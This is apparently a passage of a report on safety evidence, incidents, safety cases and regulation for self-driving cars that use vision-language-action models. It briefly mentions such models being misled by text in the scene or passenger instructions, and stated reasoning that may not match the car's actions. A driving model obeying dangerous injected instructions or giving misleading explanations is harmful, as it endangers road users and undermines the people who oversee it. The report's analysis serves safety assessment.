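Waymo's own figures cover more driving, 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in those four areas and Atlanta. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out at about three instead of 58. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

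Waymo's total mileage exceeds the 250 million miles that a fleet would need to drive without a death to match the US average. But that calculation applies to a single version of the software, and Waymo's total spans years of updates. The company's figures also combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't give a death rate.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims from 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88 percent less frequent than for human drivers in general, and injury claims were 92 percent less frequent. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

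Too much braking would be most likely to show up in rear-end crashes, which have fallen less than other types. Waymo counts 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, 48 percent fewer than the 169 expected from human drivers. For crashes between vehicles at junctions, the reduction is 96 percent. Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes.

In most rear-end crashes involving an automated car, someone else hits it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven vehicles in 2021–2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were in front about eight times as often as they were behind, while human drivers were in front and behind equally often. This could mean that driverless cars rarely run into others, that they brake in ways that cause others to hit them, or both. Waymo's total number of rear-end injury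 crashes is still well below the human figure, so any needless braking hasn't cancelled out the benefit.

Jang also found that driverless vehicles were much more often stationary than human-driven ones when a crash happened. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, 65 percent of the driverless vehicles were stationary, compared with 6 percent of the human-driven ones. The data don't show whether these cars had stopped in time to soften a crash or had stopped where nobody expected them to. The crash types are also uncertain, because a language model assigned them from the operators' descriptions, and it was right in 74 percent of the cases that Jang could check.

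None of this evidence isolates the effect of a language model. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and a separate safety check, and the company hasn't released crash rates with and without the language model. The IIHS data end in 2024, a year before Waymo described this design. The comparisons also leave out trip times and delays to other traffic, so they don't measure how efficiently the cars drive. IIHS found that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for their fleets.

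Tesla has much more mileage. According to 巨潮WAVE, cars using FSD (Supervised) had driven 10 billion miles by May 2026. But a person was supposed to be watching the road and could correct the car's mistakes, so a crash rate from those miles would measure the car and driver together.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars that stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of the junction, and drivers had to swerve around them. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some robotaxis blocked others.

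Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that its choice is the safest. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars had to wait for an answer and added to the congestion.

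A confirmation step that works on an ordinary day can fail in this way during a power cut because every car is affected at once. If remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the fleet sends 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, a car sending a new request would wait 15 minutes behind 600 others, even though each answer takes only moments.

Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. Service resumed on Sunday. The company said its confirmation rules dated from early deployment and no longer suited a fleet of its size. According to RTÉ, it began giving the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures.

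EVMagz reports that the California Public Utilities Commission, which helps license robotaxis, began a review. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. There is no evidence that a language model contributed to the stoppages.

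### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights and has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives the cause. The software had a feature to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the feature could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and move it on to clear the road, even though the car was required to wait.

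The filing attributes the fault to the new prediction method and doesn't mention a language model. Its statement that the system "reasoned" that it should proceed is not evidence that the system used one.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. The filing lists 12 citations and no collisions.

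The problem continued on 12 January 2026, when an empty Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up pupils. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that the car first stopped and asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No" and the car drove past. The software had been right to stop, so the worker's answer made the car's behaviour worse. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash.

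Asking a person is therefore not a reliable fail-safe, because the answers came too late in San Francisco and the answer in Austin was wrong. Under a safer rule for the Austin case, a remote worker could tell the car to keep waiting, but a single answer could not clear it to proceed while its sensors still detected a stop arm.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the number of vehicles as 2,895 and notes that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête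 sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because citations depend on someone noticing and reporting the violation, and schools are closed in summer.

### More decisive driving and the return to freeways

The update after the power cut was meant to make cars drive more assertively, crossing dark junctions with less hesitation. Its effect on safety is hard to judge because Waymo breaks its crash figures down by city and type of crash, not by update. A useful evaluation would compare waiting times, hard braking by other drivers and crashes at dark junctions before and after the update. The best-documented warning is the school-bus fault, in which a feature for keeping out of others' way made the car less safe.

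Waymo also extended its service to freeways, where stopping is more dangerous than on a city street. This widened the operational design domain but doesn't by itself mean that the cars drove more assertively. In May 2026, videos showed Waymo cars in freeway construction zones, and one passenger described a car driving through cones and swerving around trucks. NHTSA (2026) lists a June recall of 3,871 driving systems that could enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. The cars were due back on Bay Area freeways around the end of July with updated software (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

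Problems continued after the update. On 17 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. The order used the words "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had been using them in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

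Waymo's favourable safety comparison offers little reassurance here, because its human crash rates come from city streets and exclude freeways. A fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on familiar city streets and still handle freeway construction zones badly. No published finding attributes these incidents to a language model.

### The dispute in China

Chinese developers disagree openly about whether a driving model needs language. Those who would leave language out usually propose a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop and what each action would lead to. The disagreement is partly commercial, since each company sells the approach it defends.

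According to 巨潮WAVE, Cao Xudong, head of the driving-software company Momenta, calls VLA models a nice extra that won't fix a weak system. Cao argues that this is because they grew out of language models, whose training puts the meaning of words ahead of driving skills. Jin Yuzhi, who runs Huawei's car business, objects to turning images into text before deciding. Jin compares such a model to a student who has memorised exam questions and fails on unfamiliar ones. Huawei's system skips the language step and goes from sensor data to a world model and then to an action.

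Supporters argue that language helps a car interpret unusual scenes, respond to spoken requests and explain its decisions. 半岛网's *VLA与端到端博弈再起，自动驾驶又行至十字路口？* (2026), a reprint from the trade paper China Automotive News, compares these advantages with the simpler design and faster response of systems that convert sensor data directly into driving controls. It gives no test results for either side.

Liu Xianming, who leads XPeng's work on general-purpose AI, described VLA and world models as two pillars of the same system rather than alternatives. NIO, another carmaker, sent software with a world model to hundreds of thousands of cars in January 2026. Widespread use shows that a company trusts a design, but crash rates are needed to tell whether the design is safer.

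A self-published column on the Chinese portal Sina reports that the second generation of XPeng's VLA model reduced the measured collision rate by 16.2 percent. The column gives no sample size or comparison system. It credits the improvement to the world model inside the VLA model, so the figure, even if correct, doesn't show that generating text reduced collisions.

The published experiments support part of each position. Writing a reason first adds delay, and SimLingo gained nothing in simulation from writing text all the time, which fits Momenta's and Huawei's view. But SimLingo did clearly better when it wrote only at selected moments. Waymo similarly uses a language model for rare scenes, although nobody has published a road test that measures the benefit.

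## What must a safety case for such a vehicle argue?

Before a carmaker lets a language model choose manoeuvres on public roads, it has to argue that the car will be safe enough. It can't wait for crash records, so it relies mostly on indirect evidence from simulators, proofs and test tracks. A safety case sets out this argument so that others can look for weak points. China and the United Nations have both written documents of this kind into their new rules for automated cars.

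### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car gives way to oncoming traffic when it turns left". Evidence, such as a test log, establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. If the car gave way in 3,000 simulated turns, the argument must include reasons to expect that it would also give way in real ones.

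A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. In this example, the simulated drivers might always brake for the ego vehicle, so the claim could be false even though the test log is accurate. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) builds on Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that requires developers to search for defeaters and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is a judgement that no credible new information would overturn.

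Assurance 2.0 allows five kinds of step in an argument:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "Left turns are safe" becomes "the car crashes in fewer than one in 10 million left turns".
- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, such as a claim about simulated turns.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as seeing the oncoming car and judging the gap.
- Calculation derives a number. For example, 3,000 clean turns put the failure rate below about one in 1,000.
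- Evidence incorporation attaches the test log itself.

For language-model drivers, substitution is usually the weakest step because most of the evidence comes from simulators. This step needs a supporting claim that the simulator predicts what happens on the road, and that claim needs its own evidence.

Developers can also leave out a claim. To catch such omissions, Chen and colleagues divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after launch, and check each phase under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The remote worker's mistake in clearing a Waymo car to pass a school bus would come under "people" in the period after launch.

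Lee and colleagues explain that AI models are harder to cover in a safety case than older machines. Classical safety cases assume that engineers understand how each part behaves, but developers discover what a language model can do only after training it. If the car uses another company's model over the internet, that company may update it without notice, and the safety case then describes a model the car no longer uses. A carmaker can avoid this by keeping a fixed copy of the model in the car.

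### Four standards and where a language model strains them

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Engineers list the hazards a fault could cause, rate them, and set requirements to match. But a car driven by a language model can turn in front of a motorcycle without any such fault. Engineers also can't trace a rule like "give way to oncoming traffic" to particular lines of code, as they could in a conventional program.

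ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when everything works as designed, for example when low sun blinds a camera. Most of a language model's driving mistakes fall into this category. Under the standard, engineers look for the conditions that trigger such mistakes, which for a language model include the wording of the prompt. Bao and colleagues found that even the language the prompt was written in changed how assertively models chose to merge, so the list of possible triggers is open-ended.

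ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds a safety process for AI. It covers the quality of training and test data, monitoring while the car drives, and changes after launch. A carmaker can document its own driving recordings, but rarely the vast amount of text that the language model first learned from, especially if another company trained the model.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, lists what the safety case for a vehicle without a human driver must address. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe a particular road test. It also requires companies to track indicators after launch that would reveal a false assumption. But when the prompt or model version changes, it is hard to say which of the old evidence still applies.

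Chen and colleagues note that developers of end-to-end AI systems can't rely on meeting standards alone, because the technology lacks validated standards. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide on NewlyPossible.org, a Chinese national committee published six drafts of guidance on AI in vehicles in November 2026, including documents on developing and testing end-to-end driving systems. None of the six would be mandatory.

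### RAISE, a safety case for SimLingo

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues propose RAISE, a method for building safety cases for vision-language-action models, in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026). They apply it to SimLingo, the driving model that BLUE's researchers tested with and without text. Their main concern is instructions. For example, a car that follows spoken instructions might obey a passenger who tells it to reverse while somebody is standing behind it.

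RAISE starts with the kind of hazard analysis that ISO 26262 uses. The researchers listed five functions that SimLingo should perform, including processing camera images properly, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. They then considered nine driving situations:

- being at a junction
- changing lanes
- making a U-turn
- overtaking
- speeding up
- holding speed
- slowing down
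- stopping
- reversing

For each situation, they asked what would happen if a function failed. They rated how severe and likely the result would be and how well people could control it. They then set a safety goal for each of the most important hazards.

An ordinary hazard analysis lists only what can go wrong. RAISE adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. The car can't judge an instruction by its words alone, because "Reverse" is dangerous with a pedestrian behind the car but harmless in an empty yard.

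The safety case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. It supports this with one argument that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another that it accepts safe ones. Both are written as argument patterns, which are templates with blanks for developers to fill in. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation, and developers keep dividing the claims until they can support each of the smallest ones with a piece of evidence.

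RAISE comes closest to a claim about progress in its pattern for accepting safe instructions. A car could satisfy the other pattern by refusing every instruction, but it would make no progress. However, the paper justifies accepting safe instructions by SimLingo's need to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. A case for a real car would need a reason that concerns passengers and traffic rather than a benchmark's scoring.

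The case is explicitly limited to the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor, so it supports no conclusion about real roads without a further argument that the results carry over. The evidence is thin even within CARLA, because the method takes evidence for each of the smallest claims from the system's existing documents and the paper reports no new driving tests. SimLingo also failed about a third of the Bench2Drive routes, which are in CARLA too. This is an obvious defeater, since it is hard to reconcile with the claim "sufficiently safe to use".

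RAISE also barely covers other road users. Its nine situations mostly describe what the ego vehicle does, and none involves a driver who may or may not yield. The case assumes that other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, but real ones react to the car. Drivers may make room for a car that edges forward, or learn to push in ahead of one that always waits. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues plan to add patterns for ambiguous or hostile instructions, uncertainty and social situations in traffic.

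Text in the scene or words from a passenger can also mislead such models. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys this and other risks.

### A fuller case for one left turn

In an unprotected left turn, where traffic drives on the right, the ego vehicle crosses the oncoming lane without a green arrow. Suppose it is waiting in the junction with the oncoming lane 4 m ahead, and must travel 16 m before its rear is clear of that lane. If it accelerates from a standstill at 2 m/s², it covers t² metres in t seconds, so it clears the lane after 4 seconds.

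The car also needs up to 0.38 seconds for Alpamayo 2 Edge to react, allowing for one missed image. Adding a one-second margin brings the total gap needed to about 5.4 seconds. An oncoming car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 81 m in that time.

The top claim could be that the car turns left at junctions within its operational design domain at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, and without unreasonable delay. The table divides this into six claims.

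| Claim | Evidence needed | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: the car detects everyone who could reach its path before it is clear | Detection rates at 81 m and beyond, in all permitted light and weather, compared with a separate sensor | A lorry waiting to turn the other way hides a motorcycle |
| Decision: the model goes only when the gap is long enough | Many closed-loop turns, repeated in each scene, with drivers who yield, refuse or change their minds | A driver brakes as if to yield, then drives on |
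| Independent check: it rejects any turn that the car could neither finish nor abandon safely | A proof, and road data on how often its assumptions hold | The check and the model share the same faulty perception |
| Delay: the car acts on images no more than 0.38 seconds old | The slowest times on the car's own computer, over very long runs | The slowest decisions come at the busiest junctions |
| Fallback: the car has a safe way out at every moment of the turn | Braking and acceleration tests on wet and dry roads, with faults introduced on purpose | Stopping in the oncoming lane is itself dangerous |
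| Progress: the car waits about as long as a competent driver would | Waiting times for the car and for people at the same junctions, and how hard others brake | The car saves time by making others brake |

The perception claim depends on how fast other vehicles are travelling. If an oncoming car is travelling at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle has to see it from 108 m away. A list of detected vehicles is the same whether the lane is empty or hidden behind a lorry, so the evidence also has to show that the ego vehicle recognises which parts of the road it can't see.

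The defeater to the decision claim is that the model's stated reasoning may not determine what the car does, so testers have to count the turns themselves. Qwen and DeepSeek both showed this problem in Kumar's negotiation test.

The slower models cannot satisfy the delay claim. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds per decision in SanDRA, and an oncoming car at 15 m/s travels 83 m in that time. The gap the model classified as safe would have closed before the automated vehicle began to move.

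The fallback claim is hard to support because a stop is safe only before the car enters the oncoming lane. Accelerating at 2 m/s², the car travels t² metres in t seconds and reaches 2t m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², it needs another (2t)²/12 = t²/3 metres to stop. It stays out of the oncoming lane only if t² + t²/3 is at most 4 m, so it must start braking within 1.73 seconds of setting off. With a reaction time of 0.38 seconds, it can stop before the oncoming lane only for hazards that appear in the first 1.35 seconds.

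Once the car has committed to the turn, the safest option is usually to finish it, so the independent check has to approve the whole crossing beforehand. A human driver who has to take over on request can't be the fallback, since only a few seconds remain.

The progress claim needs a number too. Traffic engineers have a standard formula for the average wait at such a junction, if oncoming cars arrive at random:

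average wait = (e^(qT) − 1 − qT)/q

Here q is the number of oncoming cars per second and T is the shortest gap that the driver accepts, in seconds. With 1,200 oncoming cars an hour, q is 1/3. A car that accepts gaps of 5.4 seconds waits about 10 seconds on average. A car with a conservative bias that requires 10 seconds, less than twice the gap, waits about 71 seconds, or about seven times as long. The formula is crude because real cars can't drive arbitrarily close together, but it shows how quickly caution lengthens the wait in dense traffic.

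### Trusting the model or the check around it

A developer who trusts the model has to show that its decisions almost never cause a crash. To show a rate of at most one crash in 10 million turns, testers would need about 30 million independent turns without a crash, and they would have to repeat the test after every update. Trusting the model lets the car take gaps that depend on other drivers' cooperation and respond to hazards that no simple rule describes.

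A developer who trusts only the independent check assumes that the model might propose anything. Safety then depends on perception, the check, the delay and the fallback, while the model's quality mainly affects the vehicle's progress. The developer could therefore update the model without redoing most of the safety argument. SanDRA comes close to this approach.

This approach depends entirely on the proof's assumptions, and the most dangerous of them concerns the perception that the model and the check share. Suppose the model proposes an unsafe turn once in 1,000 turns, and the check wrongly approves one in 1,000 of those proposals. If the two errors are independent, an unsafe turn gets through once in a million turns. But if a tenth of the unsafe proposals arise because the car has not detected an oncoming vehicle, and the check relies on the same detections, it will approve all of these.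 An unsafe turn then gets through about once in 10,000 turns, a hundred times as often.

The check can also make the car wait too long. If it has to allow for an oncoming driver who accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout the turn, the required distance grows from 81 m to about 110 m, or 7.3 seconds at 15 m/s, and the average wait rises from 10 seconds to 24. The engineers who choose this assumption therefore limit the car's progress, however good the language model is.

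Trusting the check still seems the better basis for the safety claims, provided that it has some perception of its own, such as a separate lidar system. Requiring thirty million clean turns per update is impractical, whereas engineers can test the check's assumptions one by one. But the check can't recognise unfamiliar dangers, which a language model might. The model could therefore be allowed to make the car wait, but not to overrule the check's rejections. Its mistakes would then mostly cause delays, although needless hard braking could still lead to a rear-end crash.

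### What the law requires

China has the most specific rules. Its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4, but not automated parking. According to the summary in *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, 2026), the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver and must not pose unreasonable risks to its users or other road users.

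Chinese assessors will examine the manufacturer's safety management and its safety file, the counterpart of a safety case, for completeness and robustness. The manufacturer must then also pass tests by an independent laboratory, which confirms the car's abilities in simulation, on a track and on the road.

In *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (Xinhua, 2026), Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, says that a Level 3 car that can't continue should stop safely at the side of the road, where it doesn't obstruct traffic. The requirement is stricter for a Level 4 car, which must reach a safe area out of the way of traffic. The test scenarios include electric bicycles, which are common on Chinese roads.

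The new United Nations framework has two texts. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model that countries can write into their own law. UN Regulation No. 185 sets conditions for approving vehicles, and the countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the framework on 24 June 2026. Regulation No. 185 still had one step left in early December. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

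Under the UN rules, an automated car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulators, meet strict criteria for credibility, and they must monitor their cars after launch (UN News, 2026). A case like the one for SimLingo would therefore need evidence that the CARLA simulator meets those criteria before results from it could count.

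The UN rules leave manufacturers to work out what "competent and careful" means in practice. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarizes the draft guidance in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. According to the summary, manufacturers have to explain how they apply the idea, and no single method counts as better than the rest. This flexibility means two carmakers could choose different human drivers for comparison and both claim to have met the standard.

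Another proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of a crash during testing and, if the driving system played a part, show how the final version deals with it. This would be hard for a language model, because its written explanation may not give the real cause and one successful repeat of the scene doesn't prove that the fault is gone.

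The UN working group has listed future work on remote assistance and displays on the outside of the car, both missing from the original texts, and on changes to the safety-case requirements. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and others backed a November 2026 proposal to have the last draft amendments ready by January 2029.

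The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. The Act calls for a statement of safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves the detailed conditions for authorisation, including the evidence a company must provide, to later regulations. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

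The United States has no comparable federal approval for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which were written with human drivers in mind. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on the draft UN global regulation, including its requirement for a valid safety case, and on how it might relate to future US rules. Countries in the UN agreement can adopt all or part of such a regulation, or explain in writing why they can't. In October, NHTSA gave the UN working group a list of possible chapters, including the safety case, remote assistance and work zones, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

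### Does any law require progress?

None of these rules sets a minimum standard for progress, such as a maximum wait at a junction. The closest are the rules against getting in the way.

| Rules | Human standard for safety | Closest rule on progress |
|---|---|---|
| China, GB 44721-2026 | Qualified and attentive driver | A car that gives up should stop where it doesn't obstruct traffic |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Competent and careful driver | No unreasonable disruption of traffic |
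| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Careful and competent driver | None stated |
| US federal rules | None for automated driving | None |

The UN provision on unreasonable disruption is the most relevant to a left turn. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises the clearer guidance on it that the UK proposed in April 2026. The guidance would confirm that normal interaction is allowed even when others have to adapt their speed, such as when a car joins from a slip road or waits at an unprotected turn. This would cover both ordinary assertive merging and waiting. However, the guidance doesn't say when a wait becomes unreasonable, so a car that averages 71 seconds where a person would need 10 might still comply.

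The European Union has a more direct rule, though only for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires these parking systems to avoid any negative effect on traffic flow and to plan an effective and efficient path, but gives no figure for either requirement.

Ordinary traffic law, such as Germany's rule against driving so slowly that it obstructs traffic, can fill part of the gap. China's draft traffic law would require automated cars to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules. Shanghai requires companies testing driverless vehicles there to get staff to a stranded vehicle within 15 minutes.

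To make the progress claim convincing, the developer therefore has to set the limit in the safety case. For example, the developer could commit to keeping the car's average wait at a given set of junctions no more than a fifth longer than that of human drivers, with no more hard braking by oncoming traffic than human drivers cause. The developer should fix those numbers before testing begins, because afterwards it is easy to choose a limit that the car has already met.
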